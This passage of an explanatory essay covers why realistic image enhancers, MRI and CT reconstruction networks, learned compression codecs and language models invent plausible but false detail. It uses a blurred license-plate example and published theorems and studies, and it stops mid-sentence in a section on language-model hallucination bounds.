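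A more basic difficulty is that the formal definition assigns the minimum uncertainty to any program that always returns the same output for the same record, as EDSR and ESRGAN do. A fixed output only shifts the error distribution, which does not change its entropy, so the program's uncertainty exactly equals the inherent uncertainty. This is true even of a program that returns the same unrelated photograph for every record. Any difference the plots show between such programs must therefore come from how errors vary from one picture to the next.

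A program that always prints a crisp 8 for a smear that is probably an 8 has the least possible uncertainty, but it prints the wrong character for 40% of the cars that produce that smear. The paper nevertheless treats uncertainty and hallucination as the same thing, even writing one in brackets after the other when describing the results.

Entropy power also barely changes when the record leaves open whether a character is an 8 or a B. Suppose that a clean picture of the character has 1,000 pixels, each with a little independent grain, and that the difference between the two characters is much larger than the grain. If the record settled which character it was, the inherent uncertainty would equal the variance of the grain. Leaving the character open at 60 to 40 multiplies that uncertainty by $e^{2 \times 0.673/1000}$, where 0.673 is the entropy of the choice, an increase of about 0.13%.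 Doubling the variance of the grain would increase it by 100% without adding any false objects to the picture.

Spread can still be useful as a warning. *FixAnything* (2026) describes a system that cleans up computer-generated views of three-dimensional scenes. Across five runs on the same input, pixels varied most in places with several plausible completions, such as buildings. The quarter of pixels that varied least scored 25.7 decibels for accuracy, against 14.4 for the quarter that varied most, about a thirteenfold difference in squared error. Measuring spread at each pixel shows where the outputs vary, which a single number for the whole picture does not. *CHEM* (2025) makes the same point about the entropy measure, noting that many applications need to know which regions of an image are at risk.

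The theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that perfect conditional realism makes the error less predictable, but not that a false object will appear. The independence in its proof is more informative than the entropy, because it means that a perfectly realistic system has to choose at random whatever details the record leaves open, with no further connection to what was really there. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion without using entropy.

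### Realism and consistency together

Ohayon and colleagues considered records made from the source by a fixed rule without noise, such as a shrunken or cropped picture. They proved that a system is both perfectly realistic overall and perfectly consistent with the record if and only if it does posterior sampling.

Suppose a noiseless camera turns an 8 and a B into the same block of grey pixels, in a district where 60% of licence plates have an 8 in that place and the rest have a B. The other characters are sharp but don't help to decide between the two. To be consistent with the record, the system can print either an 8 or a B over the grey block but must leave the sharp characters unchanged. To match the frequencies of real plates, it must also print an 8 in 60% of cases. It cannot make up for too many 8s on one plate by printing more Bs on another, because each complete plate is consistent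 with only one record. The frequencies therefore have to be right for each record separately, which is what posterior sampling means.

The general proof takes one line. Perfect realism means that outputs are as common as the corresponding sources, $p_{\hat X} = p_X$. Perfect consistency means that an output x only ever comes with the record that a source x would have left, so $p_{Y|\hat X} = p_{Y|X}$. Bayes' rule then gives

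$$p_Y(y)\,p_{\hat X|Y}(x|y) = p_{\hat X}(x)\,p_{Y|\hat X}(y|x) = p_X(x)\,p_{Y|X}(y|x) = p_Y(y)\,p_{X|Y}(x|y)$$

Dividing both ends by $p_Y(y)$ shows that, for each record, the outputs have the same distribution as the real sources that produce it. Conversely, a posterior sampler draws only sources that could have produced the record, and over all records its draws have the same distribution as real sources.

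This theorem does not cover the noisy smear in the running example. Always following the lean is perfectly realistic overall, and an 8 could have produced any smear that the system turns into an 8, but the system is making the best guess, not sampling from the posterior. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) extended the result to noisy records with a stricter consistency requirement, that outputs be paired with records in the same proportions as real sources are. The best guess fails this requirement because its character always agrees with the lean of the smear, whereas the real source sometimes does not.

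For noiseless records, the theorem also explains how some perfectly realistic systems can have less squared error than posterior sampling. Some of their outputs must be inconsistent with the records they were made from, so those outputs cannot match the source exactly.

### Agreement with the record does not make a detail true

A posterior sampler may produce different outputs from the same input. For the grey block, two runs disagree 48% of the time. When they do, both outputs look like real plates and shrink to exactly the same grey pixels, but at most one shows the character that was on the car.

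In a 2023 paper, Ohayon and colleagues hid the upper three quarters of face photographs and trained networks to fill them in. Every output kept the visible quarter unchanged, so it was perfectly consistent with the input. From the same chin, a network could produce faces with different hair and different apparent genders.

Agreement between repeated runs is not strong evidence that the output is correct either. One of the networks in that experiment had a random input, like the network that produced the varied faces, but had learned to ignore it almost completely. Its pixels varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.007, against 0.105 for the varied network. Someone who ran it ten times would have seen nearly the same face each time, and might have concluded that the chin determined the rest of the face, when the agreement came from the network's training. Spread between runs is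 evidence about the record only if the system samples from the posterior. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) describes one way to check this on artificial signals with a known distribution. A region meant to hold 90% of the posterior probability should contain the true signal in 90% of trials.

Consistency does not even guarantee a plausible picture. JPEG, the common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns, divides these strengths by numbers from a table and rounds the results. The rounding loses information, so all pictures whose strengths fall within the same rounding ranges produce the same file. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (Man, Ohayon and colleagues, 2022) proves that the average of the candidate pictures is perfectly consistent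 with the file. If every candidate lies within the ranges, so does their average, however blurred it looks. The grey overlay of an 8 and a B would pass a check against its file for the same reason.

A failed check is much more informative, because it shows that the image could not have been the original. Man and colleagues found that several well-known programs for repairing JPEG pictures returned images that would not have compressed to the file they started from. Such contradictions can be corrected with little loss of realism. When they moved each strength in their own system's outputs back into its permitted range, the pictures became consistent apart from tiny numerical deviations, and a standard measure of the realism gap barely changed, from 4.76 to 4.78. The correction removes contradictions with the file, but it doesn't show which of the remaining candidates is the original.

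Jin and colleagues split each step of many diffusion systems into two parts. First, the trained model changes the picture to make it look more typical, which can introduce false details. Then a correction pulls the picture back towards the record. The correction can remove false details where the record constrains the picture, but not in regions that the record does not cover.

Some of that false detail is avoidable. Jin and colleagues made the proposals less sensitive to small disturbances without changing the correction. On photographs of faces with a large box missing, human judges who could see the original preferred the new version in 91.1% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Better engineering can evidently bring guesses closer to the truth when the old system guessed badly. Once a system samples exactly from the posterior, further improvement of this kind requires giving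 up perfect realism or perfect consistency, or finding a better record.

### Systems that always give the same answer

Many enhancement programs have no random input. By the theorem, such a program cannot be both perfectly consistent and perfectly realistic when the record is lossy, but it may come close. Ohayon and colleagues showed how with a toy problem in their 2023 paper. The source is a random point in a disc, and the record keeps only its horizontal position. A program that returns one height for each position draws a curve across the disc, and a smooth curve misses most of the points where real sources lie. A curve that zigzags rapidly passes close to every point of the disc, and a sample of its outputs looks much like a sample of real sources. But a tiny shift in the horizontal position then moves the output from the top of the disc to the bottom.

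A plate reader could do the same with the grey block. It could print an 8 or a B depending on the last digit of an irrelevant pixel's brightness, with the rule set so that 60% of plates get an 8. The output would appear to be determined by the record, but changing that pixel by one grey level could turn the 8 into a B.

In the 2024 paper, Ohayon and colleagues proved that this sensitivity is unavoidable. They used the *Lipschitz constant* K, the largest factor by which a program can magnify a small change in its input. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between pairs of output and record and pairs of source and record, which is zero only when the system is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent in the stronger sense. For any program without randomness and any lossy record,

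$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit. The theorem gives no values for the constants, so it cannot tell a buyer how sensitive a particular product must be.

To test whether the effect appears in practice, the researchers ran 14 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold on 100 photographs, using three kinds of degradation. They altered each small picture imperceptibly, by at most one grey level per pixel, choosing alterations that would have a large effect on the output. They then measured sensitivity by dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. Among the programs with close to the best combinations of realism and stability, those whose outputs better matched real photographs, given the small picture, were more sensitive. Other programs were both unrealistic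 and sensitive, which the theorem allows because it sets only a minimum sensitivity for each level of realism.

In the same paper, the researchers enhanced small, noisy pictures of faces and passed the results to an automatic classifier. Barely visible changes to the small pictures made the enhancement program add different features, which changed the classifier's answer in a noticeable share of cases. A program trained only for accuracy produced blurrier outputs but was much more stable. Anyone who bases decisions on enhanced pictures could therefore get different results from originals that look the same.

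Random input removes the need for this sensitivity, because variety in the outputs no longer has to come from accidental details in the record. In the experiment with hidden faces, Ohayon and colleagues also trained networks to resist small changes in the input. This raised the measure of the realism gap from 14.4 to 39.1 for networks without randomness, but only from 14.1 to 19.3 for networks with it, whose outputs also became more varied. The system's range of possible answers is then stable, but each run still shows the user only one of them.

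### Seven uncertain characters

The chance of getting a whole plate right falls with each character that has to be guessed. Suppose all seven characters are as doubtful as the one in the running example, each with two possible readings at 60 to 40, and independent of the others. The best guess gets any one character right with probability 0.6, and posterior sampling with probability 0.52.

| | One character | All seven |
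|---|---|---|
| Best guess is correct | 60% | 2.8% |
| Posterior sample is correct | 52% | 1.0% |
| Two runs of the best guess agree | 100% | 100% |
| Two posterior samples agree | 52% | 1.0% |

The record leaves 128 possible plates. The best guess picks the most probable one, which has a probability of only 2.8%, and prints the same seven clean characters every time. A posterior sample is right only 1.0% of the time, but two samples also agree only 1.0% of the time, so anyone who runs the sampler twice will almost certainly see that something is wrong. The two rates are equal because, given the record, the true plate has the same distribution as a sample.

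Real plates are less extreme. In the Brazilian contest, the winners read 82% of plates completely correctly, which would mean about 97% accuracy per character if errors were independent. They probably are not, since the same rain or motion blurs all seven characters at once. When errors are correlated, entirely correct plates tend to be more common than multiplying the per-character rates suggests, and wrong plates tend to have more wrong characters. Errors still compound considerably when an output has many details. If a picture or a page has 100 independent details and each is right with probability 0.99, all of them are right 37% of the time.

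The table also shows that invention doesn't require randomness. The best guess involves no random draw, yet it presents seven undetermined characters as if the smears had determined them. Iagaru and colleagues proved a more general result about systems whose outputs are realistic, consistent and close together. Suppose that the two most different sources compatible with a record are a distance L apart. If all the system's outputs for that record lie within a distance η of one another, and η is less than half of L, then for at least one compatible source the system shows a false detail of size η. A tight cluster of outputs cannot be near both of two distant sources, so if the source it misses is the true one, every output is wrong in the same way. The result also covers a system that always gives the same answer, because its outputs are as close together as possible.

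They found an example with handwritten digits, in which a network with one fixed output per record turned a 4 into a 9 while sharpening small, noisy images. When the researchers gave it 50 more noisy versions of a small image that either digit could have produced, every output was closer to the 9 than to the 4. The training set had contained no 4s, which helps explain this result, but the outputs were all consistent with their records and showed no sign of error. A measure based on spread would make this network look very reliable.

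When a record fits two characters equally or nearly so, any crisp character the system prints is a guess, whether it chooses at random or always prints the likelier one. The grey overlay shows a viewer that two characters are possible, and a blank space would show that something is missing. But neither appears on a clean, legible plate, so a system that has to match clean plates must print one character or the other, with edges as sharp as the rest.

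How strictly realism requires guessing depends on which real things the outputs have to match. Ordinary street photographs include license plates too blurred to read, so a system that matched street photographs in general could sometimes leave a plate blurred and still be realistic. But buyers of enhancement software usually want a sharp plate, which requires the system to guess the characters it can't read.

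## Invented detail in scanners, cameras and compressed files

The theorems explain why realistic systems have to guess, but not how often working systems guess wrong or what the errors look like. Medical scanning offers the best evidence on this because researchers can delete part of the data from a complete scan, have a program reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the original image.

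### Small errors in large scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strengths of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and a computer adds the waves together to form a picture. Measuring all the waves takes several minutes. Hospitals can shorten the scan by measuring only some of them and using a neural network to fill in the rest.

Developers mostly judge the results by scores averaged over the whole picture. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the squared error in decibels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical pictures. A small error barely changes these averages, even if it is dangerous. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies and calculated the effect of a program erasing the trace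 of a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a pea. On their assumptions about the rest of the error, PSNR would fall by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% rise in squared error.

Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration therefore built a test that looks at one small patch at a time. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* sets out the steps. The test takes a patch of the output and the same patch of a reference picture made from the full data, and breaks both down into wave patterns. For each level of fineness q, it then calculates how well the two sets of waves agree:

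$$\mathrm{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum \hat f_1\, \hat f_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum |\hat f_1|^2 \,\sum |\hat f_2|^2}}$$

$\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the wave strengths in the two patches (the star marks a complex conjugate), and the sums run over all waves of fineness q. The result is 1 if the waves match and near 0 if they are unrelated. Coarse waves nearly always agree, and the finest rarely do because they are mostly noise, so the useful information lies in between. The test finds the fineness at which agreement first drops below a set level, 0.75 for the MRI scans, and flags the patch if the drop comes too early. The researchers decided what counts as too early using patches that experts or an earlier theoretical method had identified as hallucinated.

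They tried it on 196 patches from brain scans of four children. One of the programs was a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one picture into another, and it was trained on images of adult brains.

| Reconstruction | Data used | Patches flagged, of 196 | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calculation | All | 2 | 30.54 |
| Standard calculation | Half | 22 | 29.23 |
| U-Net | A third | 43 | 28.18 |
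| Hand-designed method, no neural network | A third | 42 | 28.13 |
| Standard calculation | A third | 60 | 27.67 |

The U-Net's pictures looked as good as the originals. Their SSIM was only 0.025 lower than the full-data pictures', and their PSNR about 2.4 decibels lower. Yet the test flagged more than a fifth of the patches. The team reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer and found errors in nearly all of them, such as thickened grey matter, a missing fold of the brain or black bands running into the tissue.

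The paper presents this as a failure of the usual scores, which is only partly fair. PSNR ranks the five reconstructions in almost the same order as the flags do, and a loss of 2.4 decibels means about 1.7 times the squared error. The lower score did indicate an error, but it could not show where the error was, or whether it was a little extra grain or a missing fold.

The order does not hold in the same team's test on computed tomography (CT) scans, which build a picture from X-rays. Two generative adversarial networks enlarged the scans fourfold. The more advanced network scored 3.2 decibels better on PSNR, but the test flagged slightly more of its patches, 502 out of 12,032 against 451 for the older network. According to the paper, some of the extra flags may be false alarms. The errors included a single loop of bowel that came out as two and some fat that came out as air. Radiologists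 learn to look for even small amounts of air where it should not be. Errors were also more common on unfamiliar material. On scans with a sharper finish than those in its training data, the older network had 787 flagged patches instead of 451.

The test flags lost detail as well as added detail, so a flagged patch does not necessarily contain anything invented. Plain bicubic enlargement, which only interpolates smoothly between pixels, had 36.8% of its patches flagged, ten times the share for the older network. The test therefore cannot show how many of the U-Net's 43 patches contain something that was never there. It also needs the full-data picture, so it can help a developer or a regulator but not a doctor with one fast scan.

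Methods that don't use neural networks can also create false structures. The hand-designed method in the table had about as many flagged patches as the U-Net. Mai and colleagues cite a conventional filter, used for one type of brain scan, that creates dots resembling tiny bleeds.

### Planting errors to test the scores

Judging a score requires pictures with known errors, which are hard to get. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 images, and the experts' agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team therefore planted errors itself, using a diffusion model that restores degraded brain scans by repeatedly pulling the picture towards agreement with the record. Reversing the pull in a few chosen patches produced errors that contradict the record. For errors that agree with it, the team kept the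 pull but also pushed the patch away from the true picture. From 1,450 brain images they made 4,350 restorations, a third of them clean and a third with each kind of error.

Two experts tried to tell the doctored restorations from the clean ones and were right 50.5% of the time. The automatic scores did little better, even though they were computed by comparison with the original. The table gives the probability that a score rates a random doctored picture as worse than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

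| Score | Errors that contradict the record | Errors that agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| SSIM at several scales | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SHAFE, the team's own score | 0.76–0.82 | 0.72–0.75 |

The 0.21 means that the doctored picture usually got the better score, which is worse than guessing at random. SHAFE does better mainly because it gives extra weight to the worst patches, while the others average over the whole image. The FDA test used the same remedy.

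Planted errors may differ from natural ones, so the team also hand-labelled 300 outputs from three ordinary enlargement programs. On these, SHAFE scored between 0.58 and 0.79, depending on the network it used to compare features, while PSNR scored 0.58. The best version of SHAFE is still well ahead of PSNR, but the labels come from the kind of human judgement that had proved unreliable.

Kim and colleagues then trained a detector on only the output and the record, which is all a real user would have. It scored 0.91 for errors that contradict the record, 0.77 for errors that agree with it, and 0.73 on the real outputs. The detector works because the restoration programs are imperfect and their mistakes leave traces, whereas an exact posterior sampler would leave none.

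The Hallucination Index takes a different approach. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, start from the idea that ordinary noise is not hallucination. They run a program on many noisy measurements of the same object and compare the spread of its outputs, p, with a reference, q, made by adding ordinary noise to the true picture until it looks equally grainy. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two:

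$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(\hat x)\, q(\hat x)}\; d\hat x}$$

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To test it, the team added noise to electron-microscope pictures of brain tissue and then removed it with a diffusion model, 64 times for each picture. As the model ran longer, the squared error fell and the index rose. Clean shapes replaced the grain, but some of them were wrong. A viewer can recognise grain as noise but may take a wrong shape for real tissue, so a picture with less overall error may mislead more.

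A serious flaw of the index is that it gives 100% to any output presented as noise-free, however small the errors, because such an output almost never exactly matches the truth. It therefore cannot rank the clean-looking products that people are most likely to trust. It also gives only a single number for the whole picture. In the FDA team's MRI test, the distance behind the index was 0.230 for the U-Net reconstruction and 0.264 for the full-data pictures, so the U-Net scored better despite its flagged errors. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends calculating the index on small patches. Its example compares two programs that removed noise from PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The program with fewer visible inventions had the lower index.

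### What radiologists miss and catch

The 2020 fastMRI challenge was a contest in reconstructing brain scans from part of the data. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* reports that the organisers found many of the best-performing programs produced false features that SSIM did not detect. Some programs also turned abnormal structures into what looked like healthy tissue.

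Six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease, and they did not agree much. Mai and colleagues report a concordance of 0.457 for scans at four times normal speed and 0.386 at eight times, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. No automatic score can match every radiologist's ranking when the rankings differ.

Few studies compare accuracy scores with radiologists' assessments. Of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both for the same data, and none reported how closely the two correlated. Generative methods were among the least thoroughly tested. Of the studies on them, 39% recorded hallucination or a similar instability as a problem, but only 11.3% had radiologists look at the results. These percentages are minimums, since the reviewers could count only what the papers reported.

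In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) simulated prostate scans with a quarter of the data, restored them with a neural network, and ran a cancer-detection program on the results for 306 patients. Restoration raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78. The detection score, which combines the share of lesions found with the number of false alarms, was 1.58 on the full scans, 1.29 on the unrestored fast scans and 1.33 on the restored ones, and the last two do not differ significantly. The network made the images look better but did not make cancers easier to find, as one would expect if it added no information about the patient. In one case the program found a lesion that appeared only after restoration, and in another it missed a lesion that it had detected in the full scan.

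This is stronger evidence about detection software than about doctors. The team did not retrain the program on restored images, and when a radiologist judged which of 30 pairs of images were inconsistent, those judgments only weakly matched the program's results.

Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* with a different network, eight radiologists and 120 patients. The radiologists rated the images from scans run at three times normal speed as sharper than the originals. Their accuracy, measured as the probability of ranking a patient with significant cancer above one without, was 0.86 on the originals, 0.82 at triple speed and 0.80 at six times normal speed, though the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). When they also saw a second type of scan at normal speed,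 the figures were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85, so this independent record made up for much of the loss.

The result is reassuring about large losses but provides little evidence about rare ones, because only 25 of the patients had significant cancer. If a program erased one cancer in fifty, a study with 25 cancers would contain no erased cancers 60% of the time.

Sharpening an image with a network does not always mislead the people reading it. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for cancers that had spread to the brain. Their average detection score was 0.842 with a network that also sharpened the picture, against 0.797 with a standard deep-learning reconstruction, and all three raised fewer false alarms with the sharpening network. The study compared two networks, so it does not show that either matched a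 slower, fuller scan.

Ratings of picture quality are weaker evidence. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training*, two neuroradiologists compared standard stroke scans with versions that a diffusion model had rebuilt from half the data, and one of them rated the rebuilt versions higher on several measures of quality. A rebuilt scan can hardly be more faithful than the standard scan it was compared with, so these ratings must partly reflect how clean the picture looks.

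In one study that Mai and colleagues reviewed, two radiologists compared a two-minute brain scan with a ten-minute one for 66 patients and agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. This is the closest thing to a missed stroke in the reviewed studies. The software may not have made the spot harder to see, since the fast scan also used thicker slices, which can make a spot smaller than the slice look fainter. Nobody has yet measured how often scanners in everyday use erase or invent a finding.

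### Compression, where the encoder has seen the source

Compression has an advantage over restoration, because the encoder, the program that writes the file, has the source in front of it and can choose what to keep. The decoder, which turns the file back into a picture, has only the file. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, extended their earlier trade-off to this setting by adding the size of the file. They defined the *rate-distortion-perception function*:

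$$R(D,P) = \min_{\bar\Delta \le D,\; d \le P} I(X;\hat X)$$

As before, $\bar\Delta$ is the average distortion and d is the distance between the distributions of sources and outputs. $I(X;\hat X)$ is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits of information that the output carries about the source. R(D,P) is the smallest rate, in bits per item, that could keep the average error within D and the realism gap within P. Like the earlier curve, it never rises when D or P increases, and it is convex for the usual distances between distributions.

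They worked out one case exactly. Each item is a 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise a 0, the error is the share of wrong items, and the realism gap is the total variation distance. For a concrete version, suppose that an inspector photographs a very large roof on which one tile in ten is cracked, with the cracks scattered at random. The formulas give these averages per thousand tiles, rounded to whole numbers:

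| Bits per 1,000 tiles | Perfect realism required? | Wrong tiles | Cracks missed | Cracks invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 183 | No | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| 183 | Yes | 63 | 31 | 31 |
| 469 | Either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no bits, the most accurate output is a roof without cracks. A realistic roof needs 100 cracks in every thousand tiles, so the decoder has to place them at random, and about 90 land on sound tiles. With 183 bits, the most accurate system shows only 56 cracks, of which 3 are invented, and misses 47 real ones. Requiring realism with the same number of bits raises the invented cracks to 31 and lowers the missed cracks to 31, so the total error rises by a quarter, from 50 tiles to 62. An inspector who worries more about leaks than about unnecessary repairs might still prefer the realistic picture. Keeping the error at 50 tiles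 with perfect realism would take 223 bits.

The effect fades as the file grows, and at 469 bits the file determines every tile. Blau and Michaeli proved that the factor-of-two ceiling on squared error also holds for compression at any given rate. They trained networks to compress handwritten digits and found that the conflict was strongest at low rates, even when they replaced squared error with a measure designed to match human judgement.

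In lossy compression, realism reduces accuracy because a short file can distinguish only a limited number of pictures. Ten bits, for example, can distinguish at most 1,024. If the decoder has no other input, its outputs can't be as varied as real sources, so it has to add random detail to match them fully. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) gives this limit as the reason a fixed decoder can never reach perfect realism.

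*Shared randomness* makes the added detail less harmful. If the encoder and decoder have the same list of random numbers, the encoder can compute what the decoder would produce from each possible message, which it can't do when the decoder's random numbers are private. Theis and Wagner (2021), in *A Coding Theorem for the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, used this to prove that compression can reach the limit R(D,P). Both programs generate the same random list of candidate outputs, all with realistic statistics. The encoder then picks one that suits the source and sends its position in the list. The decoder's picture still contains random detail, but the encoder has selected it to fit.

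The gain from shared randomness can be large. When many numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 are compressed together at one bit each, the least possible squared error is 0.25. Hamdi and Gündüz's conditions imply that perfect realism raises this to 0.27 with enough shared randomness, but to 0.50 if the decoder's randomness is private.

Sharing that much randomness looks impractical. For the roof at 183 bits, the two programs would need to share another 286 random bits per thousand tiles, which is more than the file itself. Yet Hamdi and Gündüz know of no neural compression system whose makers have reported needing large amounts of shared randomness.

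Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) explain why in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*. Because people judge only a few pictures at a time, the researchers replaced the comparison of whole distributions with a *critic*, a rule that scores how untypical an output is. One critic might count cracked tiles. Another might measure the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses, which is usually about ten in a thousand fair tosses, whereas people who make up a sequence tend to keep the runs too short. The researchers required that, for every critic a computer could run, the outputs' average score stay bounded as the source grows longer.

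Under this definition, a system with no randomness can reach the same limit. Its makers draw a long list of realistic outputs once and build that fixed list into both programs. Each entry looks real by itself. A critic could notice that the system only uses entries from this list, but only by inspecting an impractically large batch, whose size grows exponentially with the size of the source. If the critic is allowed batches that large, the old definition applies again and the system needs shared randomness.

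The result removes the randomness but not the invented detail. The limit on accuracy is the same function as before, so a system with 183 bits would still get about 63 tiles in a thousand wrong, and half of those errors would be cracks that don't exist. Those cracks would now appear in the same places every time someone opened the file. This repeatability would make the guesses look like data, as with the networks that always filled in the same face.

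### When the original file already contains guesses

Older formats usually fail visibly. JPEG, for example, drops fine detail at low bit rates, so the images look blurry. Learned compression systems, or *codecs*, can replace the blur with generated detail. Hamdi and Gündüz note that, at very low bit rates, decoders based on generative models can produce plausible content that resembles the source in meaning but may differ in fine detail.

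Suppose a roadside camera has a clear view of a plate with an 8 in the doubtful position, and its codec has to make the file very small. One bit would be enough to record that the character is an 8 and not a B. But a codec designed for low average error gives those few strokes no more weight than the texture of the road, and may drop them. A realistic decoder then has to produce one character or the other, and with equal odds it is wrong half the time. Although the camera captured the 8 clearly, this result is worse than in the running example, where the smear at least favoured the true character.

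In this example, the compressed file is the record and the picture on the screen is an output. Anyone who still has the compressed file can check the picture against it, or decode the file with a more cautious program. If someone saves the picture in an ordinary format and deletes the compressed file, the output takes the record's place. The new file may then be the earliest one anybody has, and people will reasonably call it the original.

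Hospitals already face a version of this problem, because doctors always see a picture reconstructed from the scanner's raw measurements. For the 2026 prostate study, van Lohuizen and colleagues had to extract those measurements from the hospital's system just before the scanner maker's software turned them into pictures. For the 2024 study, the team had only finished pictures and had to simulate the measurements. If a hospital keeps only the finished picture, nobody can later test whether a suspicious spot matches what the scanner recorded.

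The same would be true of a phone that used a generative model to fill in a zoomed photograph before saving it. If the phone kept only the result, the few grey pixels the sensor recorded would be lost, and the file straight from the camera would show a sharp plate number generated by the model. The file's history would show no enhancement, because the model would have filled in the detail before the file existed.

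## Whether language models must invent facts

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how probable any passage is, and writes by drawing passages with those probabilities. When someone asks it for a stranger's birthday, its only record of that person is what training left in its *parameters*, the numbers it stores. That record is also lossy, and any date would be a plausible birthday. The theorems about images don't apply directly, because they concern a single source and one record of it, but a related theorem covers statements of fact.

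### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They assume favorable conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the world does not change, and nobody asks misleading questions. Their result depends mostly on two other assumptions, that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones and that the training text contains no clues about which unseen statements are true.

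The theorem depends on how often real text contains a fact that the training text lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate this frequency, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents. If we remove one document at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The estimate is therefore the share of documents that contain a fact the others lack, and the next document should contain a new fact about as often.

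Suppose that 1,000 documents each give one person's birthday. Of these, 200 are about people who appear in no other document, and the other 800 repeat the birthdays of 100 famous people. The single-occurrence share is 200 out of 1,000 documents, or 20%, even though two-thirds of the 300 people appear only once. About one in five new documents from the same source would give the birthday of someone not in the collection.

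Kalai and Vempala proved that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement of this kind, $\widehat{MF}$ is the single-occurrence share, and n is the number of training documents. *Calibration* is defined by dividing all possible statements into groups to which the model gives about the same probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group appear, in total, as often in real documents as in the model's output. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from this, on a scale from 0 to 1.

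With 100 million documents, a single-occurrence share of 20% and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0007, so at least 19.9% of what a perfectly calibrated model writes must be false. Such a model has to produce unseen statements about as often as they appear in real text, and its training data gives no basis for telling the true ones from a million times as many false ones. The bound can hardly be raised, because a model that repeated training facts 80% of the time and otherwise picked an unseen statement at random would be almost perfectly calibrated and would state falsehoods at most 20% of the time.

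The bound varies with the kind of fact. It gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. The theorem does not explain these errors, because books and articles appear in many lists, so few of their titles should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many references.

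### Calibration in the place of realism

Calibration plays much the same role here as realism does for images. A model that only repeated its training text would never state a falsehood in this setting, but it would fail the calibration test because a fifth of real documents contain something new. A blurred average similarly fails the realism test because real plates are crisp. To pass either test, the output has to include something that the record does not supply.

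Calibration is a much weaker requirement than realism, though. A model that gave every possible statement, true or false, the same probability would be calibrated, but nearly everything it wrote would be false, and an ideal examiner would notice at once.

The analogy also fails at perfect realism. A perfectly realistic plate reader still prints wrong characters, because an 8 that looks real can be wrong for that car. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, real documents contain only true facts, so a model whose statements exactly matched the distribution of real ones would never be wrong. No algorithm can find that model, because the training text does not show which unseen statements are true. The text theorem is therefore about what a model can learn from a limited sample, whereas the conflict between accuracy and realism in images remains even if the designer knows every probability exactly.

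The two cases are more alike when someone asks a specific question. Like a smeared character, a named person's birthday has only one right answer, and a model that always replies with a date has to pick one.

### Writing and judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to questions, and to training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". They start from the idea that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are random picks from the set E of possible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong verdicts (the letters stand for "is it valid"),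 the rate at which the model writes errors satisfies

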